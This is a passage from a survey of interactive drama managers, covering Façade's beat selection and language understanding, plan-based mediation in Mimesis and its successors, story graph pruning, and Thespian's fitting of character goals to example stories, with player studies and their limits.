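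| Candidate beat | Change in tension | Score | Chance | Chance after the player mentions Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argue about decorating | +1 | 1.00 | 67% | 53% |
| Argue about Italy | 0 | 0.37 | 24% | 39% |
| Parents telephone | −1 | 0.14 | 9% | 7% |

This is much simpler than the search in *Anchorhead*. The manager has no player model and doesn't simulate possible endings. This works because most beats don't depend on one another. The couple can argue about Italy before or after they argue about the decorating, so a poor choice seldom spoils what comes later.

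For the same reason, the manager's choice of beat often matters little. The 27 beats allow thousands of sequences, but Mateas and Stern say that few of them differ meaningfully. In 2003 they had planned about 200 beats, and they later felt they hadn't taken full advantage of the manager. The manager can follow the curve only if someone has written beats that fit it. When even the best available beat fits badly, the manager plays it anyway and the story drifts further from the curve. The program measures that drift, so during development the authors can see when they need to change or add beats.

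### From a typed remark to the next beat

*Writing Façade* includes a session in which the player calls herself Brenda. Trip suggests a martini and boasts about the drinks he makes, and Grace tells him not to get carried away. Brenda types "sure, a martini sounds great".

The program uses hundreds of rules that look for fragments of a sentence and combine them, rather than analysing the grammar of the whole sentence. Sali (2012), in *Playing with Words*, gives a simple example in which one rule marks "hello" as a greeting, another marks "grace" as a character, and a third combines the two into a greeting addressed to Grace. The rules reduce everything the player types to about 30 discourse acts, which are labels for what a remark does, such as agreeing, praising, criticising, flirting or referring to a topic. They label Brenda's remark as agreement.

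A second set of rules determines what the act means at this point in the story. Just after Trip's suggestion, the program treats "yes", "thanks", a delighted exclamation and a hug all as agreement with Trip. This grouping is specific to the drinks beat, because when Grace is complaining about the decorating, thanking her and agreeing with her need different replies.

The next part of the beat has separate lines for a player who agrees, refuses, asks for something fancier or plainer, or gives no clear answer. In response, Trip cries "Beautiful!" and trots over to the bar, while Grace suggests juice or mineral water instead. Reactions can also shift the score for whose side the player is on, which changes later lines. Trip brags confidently to a player who is neutral or on his side, but sounds desperate with one who favours Grace.

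When the beat ends, the manager updates the tension and draws another beat. In Brenda's session, the next beat is about the decorating, and Grace asks Brenda to help work out where it went wrong.

If Brenda had mentioned divorce instead, the drinks beat would have had no rule for it. A general set of rules would have inserted a short exchange about divorce, and Trip would have returned to the drinks with "About those drinks…". Mateas and Stern made such exchanges evasive so that the couple could plausibly go back to martinis. The player gets an immediate reaction, but her remark has little effect on what follows. A crisis beat halfway through does recall provocative things she has said. Mateas and Stern call immediate influence local agency and influence over the whole story global agency, and they accepted less global agency to get more local agency.

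### Characters who share a script

Grace and Trip perform in short exchanges that Mateas and Stern call joint dialogue behaviours. Each is one to five lines long and lasts a few seconds. The author writes a part for each character in ABL (A Behavior Language), a programming language made for the project, and ABL keeps the two parts synchronised. For example, Grace's part controls how she looks and moves while she listens to Trip boast about his martinis.

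The current beat determines which of these behaviours are available, so the same words from the player may get a different response after the manager changes the beat. This makes the characters only weakly autonomous. They adjust their movements to the player and can carry on with small activities of their own. Trip is still mixing Brenda's martini when the decorating argument starts, and he hands it to her while they argue. But the characters don't choose what to quarrel about or negotiate who speaks next, because the author has written that into the beat.

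Mateas and Stern argue against strongly autonomous characters because autonomy makes this kind of coordination harder to write. Wardrip-Fruin (2008), in *EP 8.5*, traces the difficulty to an assumption behind the Oz group's Woggles and the virtual pets Stern had worked on, which was that each creature must act independently. The creatures could play together only by sensing and reacting to one another, and their developers had to work around the assumption whenever they wanted joint action. This was good enough for follow-the-leader, but a married couple who interrupt each other need much closer timing. If Grace decided everything for herself, she would have to notice Trip's boast, choose to mock it and find a suitable line almost at once. Neither character would have any reason to reveal the secret needed next in the plot.

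The game developer Richard Evans disagreed in the comments on Wardrip-Fruin's *EP 8.6* (2008), arguing that characters can be both autonomous and coordinated, and that distinct individuals working within a script would produce variations nobody had to write. The games industry's usual complaint about *Façade* was that it gave too little drama for the amount of writing, and Evans blamed this on the characters' lack of autonomy. Stern accepted the complaint but not Evans's explanation, and added that he would like future characters to act on their own more often than Grace and Trip do. Wardrip-Fruin, who had called autonomous agents a limiting concept, conceded that the amount of autonomy should be a design decision. Other researchers have built dramas around characters with their own goals, but there is no version of *Façade* that works that way, so comparing the two approaches remains a matter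 of judgement.

### The price of writing it all

*Façade* contains about 2,500 joint dialogue behaviours, and a session uses at most a quarter of the material. Most of the behaviours have three to five versions to suit different levels of tension and the player's apparent loyalties, and most versions have two to four alternative wordings. In *Structuring Content in the Façade Interactive Drama Architecture*, Mateas and Stern estimate that the writing alone took about three person-years, on top of building the software. In his 2008 reply to Evans, Stern gave a lower estimate of under two person-years for the beats, out of six for the whole project. He thought two trained people could use the finished software to make a similar drama in less than a year. Both estimates of the writing time are high for a 20-minute play, even one that people are meant to replay.

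The amount of writing required affected how the program treated players. The drinks beat was supposed to cover two levels of tension and three player attitudes (neutral, siding with Grace or siding with Trip), which makes six combinations. To save writing, Mateas and Stern cut these to four. Trip would brag in the same way to a neutral player as to an ally, and if the player was still neutral when the tension rose, the program would assign the player a side. It could therefore record a loyalty that the player had never expressed.

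Façade's creators estimated that the characters gave a prompt, specific and meaningful response about 25% of the time. Responses were coarser or slower about 40% of the time and shallower still another 25%. In the remaining 10%, the characters reacted little or not at all. Some of the shortfall was deliberate, because the creators sometimes had to narrow the story to keep it moving. More often, they said, they hadn't written enough material.

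### When the program misread the player

Mateas and Stern estimated that language understanding failed about 30% of the time. Mehta, Dow and colleagues (2007) measured the failure rate with 12 players in *Evaluating a Conversation-Centered Interactive Drama*. Each player played once by typing and twice by speaking, while a hidden operator entered the spoken words. The researchers then replayed the odd moments on video and asked the players how they had interpreted them. The program identified the right discourse act for 73% of remarks. It chose a wrong one for 9%, found none for 7% and produced contradictory ones for 3%. Typing problems accounted for 5%.

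Many of these failures did little harm. When the program couldn't interpret a remark, the characters could brush it aside with something like "Yeah… As I was saying…", and players tended to find a reason for it, such as that Grace didn't want to discuss the subject or that the couple were too busy listening to each other. One player mentioned Italy only once, but when Trip complained that she kept talking about it, she concluded that something atrocious must have happened there.

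*Preliminary Evaluation of the Interactive Drama Facade*, an earlier study by Knickmeyer and Mateas, reported similar findings. Eight people played twice and commented on recordings of their sessions. At least once, each player reacted to an inappropriate response with sympathy for a character or irritation at the character's personality. Four became curious about something such a response had revealed about the couple's past, and six changed tactics after one. Six players said they had enjoyed the drama and would play again. Players considered a larger share of responses appropriate in the second session, which suggests that they were learning what the program could handle.

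Players were much less forgiving when the characters took a remark to mean its opposite. In one session, Grace said she could return her new furniture, and the player asked why she would do that. The player meant to defend the decorating, but Grace thanked them for finally being honest about it. Mehta and colleagues traced such reversals to two parts of the program. The language rules found both a positive and a negative meaning in the remark. The rules for choosing a reaction then favoured the negative one because conflict makes better drama, which turned an uncertain reading into a definite mistake. The researchers suggested treating contradictory readings as if the program had understood nothing, since players coped better with that, but they hadn't tested the change.

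Timing also caused some misreadings. One player was typing "ok" to agree with Trip when Grace asked whether the player blamed her for everything, and the program took the "ok" as a yes to Grace. Confusion over who was being addressed affected only 1% of turns, but it badly disrupted the conversation when it happened.

Conversations also went badly when characters stated what they thought the player meant. When one player suggested that the couple talk in private, Grace replied that the player was calling her uncommunicative. A booking system normally repeats a request so that the customer can correct it. In *Façade*, doing this exposed how poorly the program had interpreted the player, whereas a vague reply left room for the player's imagination.

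That is good for the drama, but it makes players' enjoyment a poor guide to how well the program understands them. Wardrip-Fruin describes a player who pretended to be a zombie and typed only variations on "Brains!!". When this player answered the telephone, Trip's mother decided she had the wrong number, and the evening continued. The studies are also small, and Mateas co-authored both. Mehta and colleagues chose moments to discuss by looking for apparent breakdowns, so their interviews are better evidence of how players interpret failures than of how often failures bother them.

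### Menus and pauses

Sali, a doctoral student of Mateas, modified the interface to see how much of the trouble it caused. In the first experiment, 35 students from a game design course played the original and two versions with menus. One menu listed complete sentences and the other brief descriptions of each response. Every option led straight to the correct discourse act, which eliminated errors in interpreting the player's language.

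Of the 35 players, 25 found typing the hardest method and 23 felt least in control when using it. Yet 19 found it the most engaging, and more than half said they enjoyed it most, although the questionnaires showed no significant difference in enjoyment. Players felt most in control with the brief menu, while the full sentences made them most eager to move the story forward. Players evidently valued being able to say anything, even though the program often misunderstood them.

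More realism didn't necessarily help. Sali also summarises *Presence and Engagement in an Interactive Drama* (Dow, Mehta and colleagues, 2007), in which a headset projected Grace and Trip into a real room. Half of the 12 players preferred a desktop version because they wanted some distance from the quarrel.

The menus waited for an answer and the original didn't, so the menu experiment left open whether players of the original felt powerless because the program misread them or because the couple talked too fast. Sali's second experiment, with 21 players, kept the typing and the language rules and changed only the timing. One version froze the action as soon as the player began to type. The other accepted remarks only at set points, where it stopped and prompted the player to type one.

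Fifteen of the 21 players said the original gave them the least control. Eleven felt most in control with the prompts, even though the prompts let them speak less often. Eleven chose the version that froze as the most engaging, compared with six who chose the original. Many complained that in the original, Grace and Trip changed the subject before players could finish typing. The language rules were the same in all three versions, so the pace caused much of the loss of control. Mateas and Stern had kept the couple talking to maintain the dramatic intensity.

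## Repairing the plot when a player breaks it: Mimesis and its successors

*Façade* can skip the argument about Italy and still reach an ending because few of its beats depend on one another. The events of the country-house mystery do, so it can't continue as easily once the detective has shot the gardener. R. Michael Young's group at North Carolina State University built a manager called Mimesis for stories of this kind. Young and Riedl's *Towards an Architecture for Intelligent Control of Narrative in Interactive Virtual Worlds* describes how Mimesis connected the commercial shooting game *Unreal Tournament* to a planner, a program that searches for a series of actions leading from a starting situation to a goal. The group used "mediation" to mean handling a player action that threatens the planned story.

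### A story as a plan

A planner needs to know each action's preconditions (the facts that must hold before it can happen) and effects (the facts it changes). The table shows an invented ending for the country-house mystery, in which the author wants the household to learn that the nephew burned the letter. At the start, the gardener is alive and has seen him do it.

| Step | Preconditions | Effect |
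|---|---|---|
| 1. The detective finds a scrap of the letter | The scrap is in the grate | She has the scrap |
| 2. She shows it to the gardener | She has the scrap, and he is alive | He is willing to talk |
| 3. He names the nephew in the library | He is alive, saw the burning and is willing to talk | The household knows the truth |

The planner works backwards from the goal. Step 3 achieves it, so the planner adds that step. Step 3 needs a gardener who is willing to talk, so it adds step 2, and it continues until the starting situation or an earlier step supplies every precondition. Each time it matches a fact to the step that needs it, it records a causal link:

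s₁ —e→ s₂

This means step s₁ makes fact e true and step s₂ relies on it. In the example, one link runs from step 2 to step 3 and carries the fact that the gardener is willing to talk. Another runs from the starting situation to step 3 and carries the fact that he is alive.

An action threatens a link if it makes e false between s₁ and s₂. Shooting the gardener dead threatens the plan any time before he names the nephew. After that, no link depends on him, so his death wouldn't affect the plan.

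In Mimesis, a component called the Mediator checks each of the player's commands before the game carries it out. *Proactive Mediation in Plan-Based Narrative Environments* (Harris, 2005), a master's thesis that Young supervised, divides these commands into three classes. Finding the scrap is "constituent" because it is part of the plan. Chatting to the cook is "consistent" because it is outside the plan but breaks no link. Shooting the gardener is "exceptional" because it does break one. Most of what players do is consistent, so the manager rarely has to act.

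This test checks only whether the remaining steps can still take place, so it misses much of what would spoil a story. Shooting the cook also counts as consistent, because no step needs her. The other characters will then gather in the library as though nothing had happened, unless someone has written reactions for them. The *Anchorhead* managers, by contrast, scored whole stories.

### Accommodation and intervention

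Accommodation means letting the shot kill the gardener and finding a new plan. If the starting situation records that the cook was also watching from the scullery window, the detective can show the scrap to the cook, who names the nephew in the gardener's place. Some accommodations are much smaller, such as moving a scene to a different path when the player takes an unexpected turn.

Intervention keeps the original plan and changes what the player's action does. Mimesis replaces the action with a failure mode, a similar-looking action with harmless effects, so the detective fires but misses. In Young and Riedl's example, a player tries to turn a nuclear reactor's control dial to a dangerous setting and the dial jams. An author has to write these failure modes in advance.

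The planner chooses between replanning and intervening by weighing the computing needed for a new plan against the damage that intervention would do to the player's sense of agency. These have no common unit, so somebody has to decide how much computing time is justified to let the detective hit what she aims at. If there is no other witness and no suitable failure mode, neither response is available, and the system must either let the plan fail or tell the player that she can't do that.

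Young and Riedl describe the design of Mimesis but report no tests with players. IDSwiki, a wiki covering interactive storytelling systems, lists video demonstrations of accommodation and intervention in a first-person shooter. The videos show that the mechanism ran, but not what players thought of it.

### A tree of alternative plans

A planner may take too long to find a new story after the player breaks the current one. Zocalo, the group's successor to Mimesis, therefore prepares its responses in advance. It finds every player action that could break a link in the plan, notes when the player could perform it, and stores a ranked list of responses in a table. Each new plan needs its own table because the player may disrupt that plan too, so the plans and their tables form a tree.

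According to Harris, play begins as soon as the first table contains the interventions, and Zocalo adds the accommodations once the planner has completed all of them. If an accommodation isn't ready in time, the system uses an intervention instead. A detective who shoots early may therefore miss simply because the planner hasn't finished working out the alternatives.

The tree resembles a branching story, but each node of a branching story is a scene that leads to a choice the author has listed, whereas each node in a tree of plans is a complete story that will run to its end unless the player breaks it. She can act at any time, including while a character is doing something else, and the planner works out the branches from a single plot and a list of possible actions. Any branching story can be converted into a tree of plans as long as it never returns to an earlier scene, since every plan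 has to end.

Stored plans can also go out of date. Suppose the detective shoots the cook first, which breaks no link, and then the gardener. The stored response to the gardener's death relies on the cook. The system in *Dynamic Experience Management in Virtual Worlds for Entertainment, Education, and Training* (Riedl, Stern and colleagues, 2008) records such changes even when they are harmless at the time. If one of them breaks the replacement plan, the system moves further down the tree until it finds a plan that still works.

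The tree can be infinitely deep, so a designer has to limit it. Riedl and colleagues capped theirs at six levels and used a simple player model to focus on the more likely disruptions. In *The General Mediation Engine*, Robertson and Young (2014) instead expand the tree during play.

### Removing the opportunity

Intervention can come too late to be fair to the player. Harris imagines someone who besieges a castle, captures the nobleman inside and then finds that every swing of her sword misses. She has put all that effort into something the system was never going to allow.

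Harris's alternative, proactive mediation, first predicts what the player is trying to do. Plan recognition software compares her actions so far with a library of possible plans and proposes how she will continue. The mediator merges this prediction with the story plan, finds the steps that would break a link, and traces the earlier steps that make them possible. It can then change the story well before the player reaches the harmful act.

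In the test story, about corporate espionage, the player is a secret agent looking for documents in her boss's office. An accomplice gives her a master key, and the author wants the boss to take the lift to the seventh floor and catch her. But in the predicted plan, she uses the key to enter the power room and sabotage the lift. The table lists the five responses, along with equivalents for a case where the butler gives a detective a master key that also opens the gun room.

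| Response | Espionage story | Country-house equivalent | Seconds to compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution: an earlier action fails | The power-room door jams | The gun-room door jams | 0.04 |
| Aversion: something blocks an earlier action | A guard watches the power room | A constable watches the gun room | 0.07 |
| Disablement: the story withholds what she needs | The accomplice gives her a key to the office only | The butler gives her a key that doesn't fit the gun room | 0.06 |
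| Reordering: the opportunity comes too late to matter | The accomplice waits until the boss is upstairs | The butler waits until the gardener has spoken | 0.01 |
| Accommodation: the story adapts | The boss takes the stairs | The cook gives the evidence | 1.17 |

The times are averages of three runs on a desktop computer of the period. Reordering was fastest because it needed no new planning, while accommodation meant rebuilding a large part of the story. Proactive accommodation has one advantage over the ordinary kind, in that it can alter events before the disruption. The cook could mention the scullery window over breakfast, so that her later evidence wouldn't seem abrupt.

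Harris supplied the predicted plan by hand and left the connection to plan recognition software for later work. The test therefore shows that the program can find repairs when the prediction is right, but not how often a prediction would be right or whether players would prefer the results. Harris guarded against one kind of error by never making the story wait for an action that the player is only expected to take. But a detective who wanted a torch from the gun room would still find the door jammed if the program wrongly predicted that she was planning a murder.

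Some of these changes could be as conspicuous as a missed shot. The system posts the guard by changing the world directly and instantly, so that the player has no time to act first. Harris gives a more extreme example, in which a player opens a book and watches it close itself. To avoid this, the author has to add preconditions about what the player knows or can see.

### Changing what the player has not seen

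In *Invisible Dynamic Mechanic Adjustment in Virtual Reality Games*, Robertson, Cardona-Rivera and Young build that precaution into the manager. The game's author supplies several versions of the world's rules, and the manager can switch between them if nothing the player has seen contradicts the new version.

Suppose the detective takes an old pistol from the study wall. Under one set of rules it fires bullets, and under another it is a stage prop that fires blanks. If she shoots the gardener, the manager can adopt the second set, and the gardener faints from fright. He survives, as he would have if the shot had missed, but nothing contradicts what she knew about the pistol. If she had already seen it kill a pheasant, the manager would have to find another way to repair the plot.

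A set of logical rules determines what the player has observed. The simplest rule assumes she has observed everything in the same place as her. The program compares the story so far under both versions of the world and rejects the new version if any fact or action she observed differs. This is cautious, since people don't notice everything in a room, and the researchers propose a finer rule for virtual reality headsets. Neither rule accounts for what a returning player may remember from earlier games, such as that the pistol was real. Developers who test AI agents in staged worlds also have to keep the staging consistent with what the agent has already found out.

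Such care is worthwhile only if players notice contradictions, and the researchers used text stories to test whether they do. They recruited 115 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online tasks, and gave each ten short Westerns, three for practice and seven for the test. In one story the player sells snake oil, and the text makes clear that it cures nothing. Two men lie dying of gunshot wounds, and the player chooses which one to treat. Both men die in the consistent version, while the oil heals them both in the inconsistent one.

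The text appeared one line at a time, and the program measured how long each reader spent on the line that revealed the outcome. The researchers analyzed only the 86 participants who had answered at least five of ten comprehension questions correctly. These readers spent an average of 2,302 milliseconds on inconsistent outcomes and 2,058 on consistent ones, a difference of 244 milliseconds (p = 0.017). Earlier reading research had found delays of about 200 to 300 milliseconds when a story contradicted itself.

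The result is plausible but not strong. The difference is only about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the analysis treated 591 readings as independent although each person had supplied several. The comprehension check was also lenient, because the questions were all yes or no and someone guessing at random would have passed 62% of the time. Inattentive readers are more likely to have hidden a difference than created one, though. A pause of a quarter of a second shows that readers noticed the contradiction, but not that it bothered them.

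The belief that players lose trust in a world when they notice that it has altered an outcome therefore rests mostly on argument and on individual reactions, such as that of the *Anchorhead* player who felt manipulated. Designers still take the risk seriously. Robertson and colleagues report that later managers of the same type as Mimesis dropped intervention because it could break the player's suspension of disbelief. Their example of a visible change in the rules is *The Elder Scrolls V: Skyrim*, where characters who are essential to the plot drop to one knee when they should die.

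### Red Riding Hood and the marketplace

Riedl and colleagues, including Andrew Stern, one of *Façade*'s creators, were among those who dropped the technique of changing the effect of a player's action. Their drama manager, the Automated Story Director, never does this. A person writes the preferred plot and also specifies "islands", situations that a replacement plot should still pass through.

They tried this in a text version of *Little Red Riding Hood* in which the player is the hunter. The islands require that something eats Red and something eats Granny, and the ending requires that both get out again. If the hunter kills the wolf too early, a fairy brings it back to life. If the fairy is dead too, a monster called Grendel can take the wolf's place. The team added the fairy and Grendel because the original tale had too few characters for the manager to work with.

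When a player breaks a link, the planner tries four repairs in a fixed order. In the country-house mystery, where the author might make the gathering in the library an island, they would work like this:

1. It looks for another way to supply the missing fact and keeps the rest of the plan. A fairy could revive the gardener, but a realistic mystery offers nothing similar.
2. It removes the steps that depended on the missing fact but keeps the islands. The cook names the nephew in the library.
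3. It removes the islands that depended on the fact too. The cook tells the detective privately, and nobody gathers in the library.
4. It discards the plan and takes another ending from a list that the author has put in order of preference. The nephew escapes abroad.

If all four fail, the manager stops directing and lets the characters act on their own. The order of the four specifies which parts of the author's intent the manager may give up first. In *Anchorhead*, an author could express such priorities only through the weights in a formula.

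Most players of *Little Red Riding Hood* watched the story and acted only when it was time for the rescue. Others treated it as a contest and learned to keep disrupting the plot until the manager stopped trying to have Red and Granny eaten. The team describes this evidence as anecdotal.

The characters are more independent than Grace and Trip, although the team wrote them in ABL, the language made for *Façade*. When the manager isn't directing them, they follow their own routines. A shopkeeper, for example, unlocks the shop, unpacks boxes and chats with an assistant. The manager gives characters goals and lists of facts they must not disturb. These prohibitions come directly from the causal links and cover any fact that is already true and that a later step still needs. They don't apply to the player, who could kill the gardener in the mystery before he had spoken, although no other character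 could.

Within those limits, the characters decide how to carry out the plot. The wolf chooses whether to eat Red or Granny first, and it can perform several versions of its famous conversation with Red. Because the plan covers only major events, little that a player says or does can threaten it, so the characters can respond to the player without consulting the manager.

The same system runs IN-TALE, a prototype for training soldiers in leadership and cultural awareness. The trainee plays a captain who keeps order in a foreign marketplace. A merchant named Saleh appears hostile but is harmless, while another, Hasan, appears friendly but is planning to plant a bomb. The bomb is a dud, but it still causes panic in the market. The two islands are situations the trainee can learn from. One gives the trainee a chance to see through the two men's behaviour, and the other lets the trainee practise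 restoring order after the panic.

A perceptive captain may arrest Hasan before he gets the bomb. The local magistrate then releases him, since he hasn't committed a crime. If the captain finds the bomb on him, the magistrate can't let him go, so an accomplice uses the arrest to start a riot. If Hasan has already planted the bomb and the captain finds it and has it disarmed, Hasan gets another one. The world contains a limited number of bombs, so the planner eventually has to resort to something else, such as a sniper attack.

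Each repair makes sense by itself and preserves what the author asked for, but users sometimes found the repeated attempts "absurd, obsessive, or frustrating". The planner chooses the simplest repair because the team assumed that the plot closest to the original would best preserve the author's intent. This protects the lesson about restoring order but perhaps weakens the one about observation, because a captain who identifies the bomber may face much the same disorder as one who doesn't. The team hadn't assessed the teaching value of the scenario or its alternatives, so there is no evidence of what trainees would have learned.

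IN-TALE's tree contained more than 2,000 plans, although its depth limit let a player change the plot only five times in a session. At each point, a player could disrupt the current plan in nearly three ways on average. Most of the alternative plans differed from one another in only one or two details.

### What the planner has to know

More computing power would allow a larger tree, but it wouldn't make the plots in it better. Planners look for efficient solutions, and Riedl and colleagues point out that the most efficient solution often makes a poor story. They knew of no adequate computational model of a good story. Harris noticed a related fault in the espionage story, where the boss takes the stairs only because he has to be on the seventh floor for the plot to work.

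The planner also needs a symbolic description of everything that matters to the plot. *Unreal Tournament* had no such description, so the Mimesis team had to match every action in the planner to a piece of game code. The planner treated actions as instantaneous, but the game's animations took time, so another program had to watch each action until it succeeded or failed. The 2008 system uses a separate monitor for every fact that could affect the plan, including what characters believe. If the detective insults the gardener so badly that he would never help her, but the symbolic description doesn't include his feelings, the plan remains valid and he will still go to the library and name the nephew.

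Writing the description can take less work than this suggests. For a workshop in 2006, the team converted its system from IN-TALE to *Little Red Riding Hood* in three weeks. A programmer who knew planning wrote the rules of the fairy-tale world in a couple of days, and most of the remaining time went into the characters. The planner can determine that the wolf must eat Red, but a person still has to write the wolf's dialogue.

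## Characters with goals of their own: IDA, story graph pruning, Thespian and FearNot!

Harris's planner sent the boss to the seventh floor without checking whether he had a reason to go there. Other researchers started with characters that pursue goals of their own, so anyone who wants a particular story has to work through those goals. A director can give the characters new goals during play, or a program can remove some of their options beforehand. The author can also tune the goals until the characters act out the intended story unprompted, or set up a promising situation and let the characters act on their own.

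### A director that hands out goals

In the Interactive Drama Architecture (IDA), a program called the director decides what should happen next and gives a character a goal, and the character works out how to achieve it. Magerko presented this in *A Proposal for an Interactive Drama Architecture* (2002) as a compromise between a plot that emerges from the characters and one that a director controls throughout.

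The author writes a series of scenes in a fixed order. Each has a starting situation and a set of events that must happen before the next scene can begin. The author can leave roles open, for instance by requiring that whoever becomes closest to the player later betrays her. Once the director has chosen a character for that role, the choice holds for the rest of the story.

In the country-house mystery, the author might require somebody in the household to tell the detective that the gardener was up late. The director could give that goal to the cook, who would decide for herself whether to find the detective or wait for her in the kitchen. In *Façade*, where the characters are only weakly autonomous, the author has already written such decisions into the beat.

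Magerko expected this division of labour to allow broader directions. If a scene was dragging, the director could tell the characters to finish it quickly, as improvising actors often tell each other. The author could reuse characters in other scenes and stories, and they would keep behaving sensibly if the director met a situation it could not handle.

Some player actions do permanent damage to a plot, and Magerko wanted the director to recognise these and help the player avoid them. A model of the player's current goals would help, and other researchers had already built one for a text-based multiplayer game. But Magerko made the proposal before there was a working director, so it contains no figures for how often such predictions would be right. The author would also have to write the directions that encourage each event, because Magerko had no method for generating them. A wrong prediction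 would probably do less harm here than in Harris's system, where it could jam a door, because it would only send the cook on an unnecessary errand.

The test game was *Haunt 2*, a haunted-house mystery built on *Unreal Tournament*. *AI Characters and Directors for Interactive Computer Games*, by Magerko, Laird and colleagues, describes a design in which the game's success would depend on the quality of its characters, which ran on an AI engine called Soar.

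### Deleting what characters should not do

A director that intervenes during play may act too late. Ware, Garcia and colleagues (2019) avoided this in *Multi-Agent Narrative Experience Management as Story Graph Pruning* by working out every possible story in advance. A story graph has a node for each state of the world and an arrow for each action that leads from one state to another. The program starts with all the actions and deletes unwanted ones until each character has at most one possible action in any state.

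In their small test game, the player has a gold coin and must buy medicine for her sick grandmother. A merchant at the market sells medicine and a sword, a guard watches for criminals, and a bandit at a nearby camp wants more valuables. The game has four places and seven kinds of action, including buying, stealing, attacking and reporting the bandit. It ends when the player gets home with the medicine or dies.

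The program never deletes an action that only the player has to agree to. It can delete a purchase, since the merchant has to agree too. For the characters, it applies these rules in order.

| Rule | Example | States left (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only actions that a character believes could lead to one of its goals | The bandit may rob the player because he wants her coin | 388.3 |
| Prefer the shorter plan | The guard attacks with his own sword and doesn't stop to pick up another | 93.6 |
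| If the character expects the player to act towards the same goal, let her | The merchant waits at the market and doesn't bring the medicine to her house | 58.2 |
| Keep more endings open | The bandit robs the player and doesn't kill her | 52.3 |
| Pursue the most important goal first | The guard kills the bandit before returning to his post | 30.1 |

The program then breaks up loops in which characters would repeat themselves, and if a character still has several options, it picks one arbitrarily. That leaves about 20.4 million states. Finally, it deletes character actions that could lead to a dead end, a state from which the game can never finish. This removes only ten more states, but a player who reached a dead end would be stuck. The actions that lead to a dead end may come many steps before it, so a manager that looks one or two steps ahead can't be sure of avoiding them.

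The order of the rules matters, and so do their exceptions. If the player buys the sword, the bandit can no longer rob her, because characters can steal only from someone unarmed. He can still kill her and take the coin. Killing her rules out every other ending, but the rule about endings never removes a character's last option, so he attacks. Without that exception, the bandit would follow the player everywhere, always one step from killing her.

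Mimesis could make a player's shot miss to save the plot, but this manager never has to, because it guarantees that an ending always remains possible. That ending may be the player's death, and she doesn't have to pursue it. Building the graph that provides this guarantee took several days on a supercomputer with 1.5 terabytes of memory, even with characters' plans limited to three actions. Ware and colleagues say that most stories will be too large for a full graph, and they hope that what they learned can guide managers that explore only part of one.

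To save memory, the graph also leaves out how the story reached its current state. A guard who has walked to the crossroads to kill the bandit has no record of why he went, and he also wants to be at his post. Without the rule about the most important goal, he would walk back and forth forever.

Twenty people, mostly computer science students, played this version and one with random characters. In the random version, the program gave characters an action in 75% of states, choosing at random from everything physically possible. At first these characters killed the player so often that she rarely got home with the medicine, so the team guaranteed that the simplest winning route would work. Everyone played each version at least twice and then said which version each statement described better.

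| Statement | Chose pruned version | Chose random version |
|---|---|---|
| The characters tried to accomplish their goals | 18 | 2 |
| The characters felt realistic | 16 | 4 |
| My actions had a significant effect on the story | 16 | 4 |
| The characters reacted only to what they saw | 13 | 7 |

The last result could be chance. The result about players' own actions is more interesting because players felt they had more influence when the characters had reasons for what they did, even though both versions let players do anything the rules of the world permitted.

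The random characters also did surprisingly well. After their first game, players tended to agree with all four statements whichever version they had seen. Several invented elaborate explanations for random events and said they enjoyed the "plot twists". *Façade*'s players had similarly excused misunderstandings. A manager tested without another version for comparison could therefore seem to produce believable characters when much of that believability comes from the players' own explanations.

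Ware's group later used pruning for training. *Intelligent De-Escalation Training via Emotion-Inspired Narrative Planning* describes a virtual reality system, still in development, that teaches police officers to calm a confrontation. Fisher, Siler and Ware want a scenario to end badly if and only if the trainee's mistakes make that possible. IN-TALE, by contrast, could end in disorder however well the trainee did.

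### Fitting goals to example stories

Pruning removes actions but does not change the characters' goals, so someone still has to choose goals that will produce a good story. Thespian, a system from the University of Southern California, derives part of that choice from examples. The author lists each character's possible goals, describes how actions affect them and writes one or more stories as plain sequences of actions. The program then searches for weights on the goals that would make each character choose its scripted actions unprompted, a step that Si, Marsella and Pynadath (2005) call fitting in *Thespian*.

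A character chooses an action by looking a few turns ahead, predicting how the others will respond and comparing how well each option satisfies its goals. Fitting works backwards from the choices in the example story to the weights on those goals. Whenever a character acts in the story, the program requires that action to score at least as well as each alternative, which rules out any weights that would make an alternative score higher.

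Si (2010), in *Thespian*, a doctoral dissertation on the same system, gives an example with a wolf that has two goals, staying alive and not starving. The wolf is alive (1) and starving (0). Eating Red would raise the second number to 0.5, but a woodcutter is close by and would kill the wolf, which reduces the first number to 0. In the author's story, the wolf eats her anyway. If f is the weight on food and s the weight on survival, eating must beat doing nothing:

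0.5f + 0s > 0f + 1s

so f > 2s

The wolf must care more than twice as much about food as about survival. (The inequality printed in the dissertation has 0.5f on both sides, which contradicts the description and which no positive weights could satisfy.)

Suppose the author adds a second story, in which an equally hungry wolf sees the woodcutter and leaves Red alone. That requires f < 2s, so no weights fit both stories. The program reports that it can't fit the character, which is useful because it shows the author that the two stories require wolves with different weights. The author then has to change either the stories or the rules of the world. One solution is to make the wolf in the first story unaware of the woodcutter. It then expects to eat and survive, so the comparison becomes 0.5f + s > s, which is true for any positive f. Equal weights would now fit both stories.

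Finding weights that fit the examples can be misleading, since many other weights may fit them too. With only the first story, weights of 2.1 for food and 1 for survival fit, and so do weights of 10 and 1. But if the wolf could take a smaller meal worth 0.2 at the same fatal risk, a wolf with the first set of weights would refuse (0.42 against 1) and one with the second set would accept (2 against 1). Thespian picks the weights closest to the author's initial guesses unless the author prefers to choose.

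Si and colleagues used fitting in a system that taught soldiers Arabic and local customs. The learner plays a sergeant who arrives in a town and has to find its most senior official. In one example story, he introduces himself politely and two local men, one old and one young, help him. In another, he is less careful and the young man accuses him of working for the CIA. The program gave the old man weights of 0.5 for social norms, 0.5 for safety and 0.1 for being liked. The young man's were 1.0 for safety and 0.05 for each of the others. When the team varied the sergeant's behaviour from very rude to excessively polite, both men acted in character. The team reports no ratings from learners, but the method was practical enough that authors had created nearly a hundred characters with it by 2010.

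Characters with fitted goals can behave oddly when the situation changes. The team also modelled the Grimms' tale of a fisherman whose greedy wife keeps demanding more from an enchanted fish. When they replaced the wife's goals with her unassuming husband's, she went on making demands. The fisherman cared a great deal about being loved, and in this story world a character felt more loved whenever someone granted a request. The wife expected her husband always to agree, so she kept asking even though she no longer cared about what the fish provided. The team stopped her by changing the rules so that each request her husband passed to the fish hurt her self-esteem. People who train values into AI models from examples face a similar problem, since good behaviour in the examples doesn't reveal which goal produced it.

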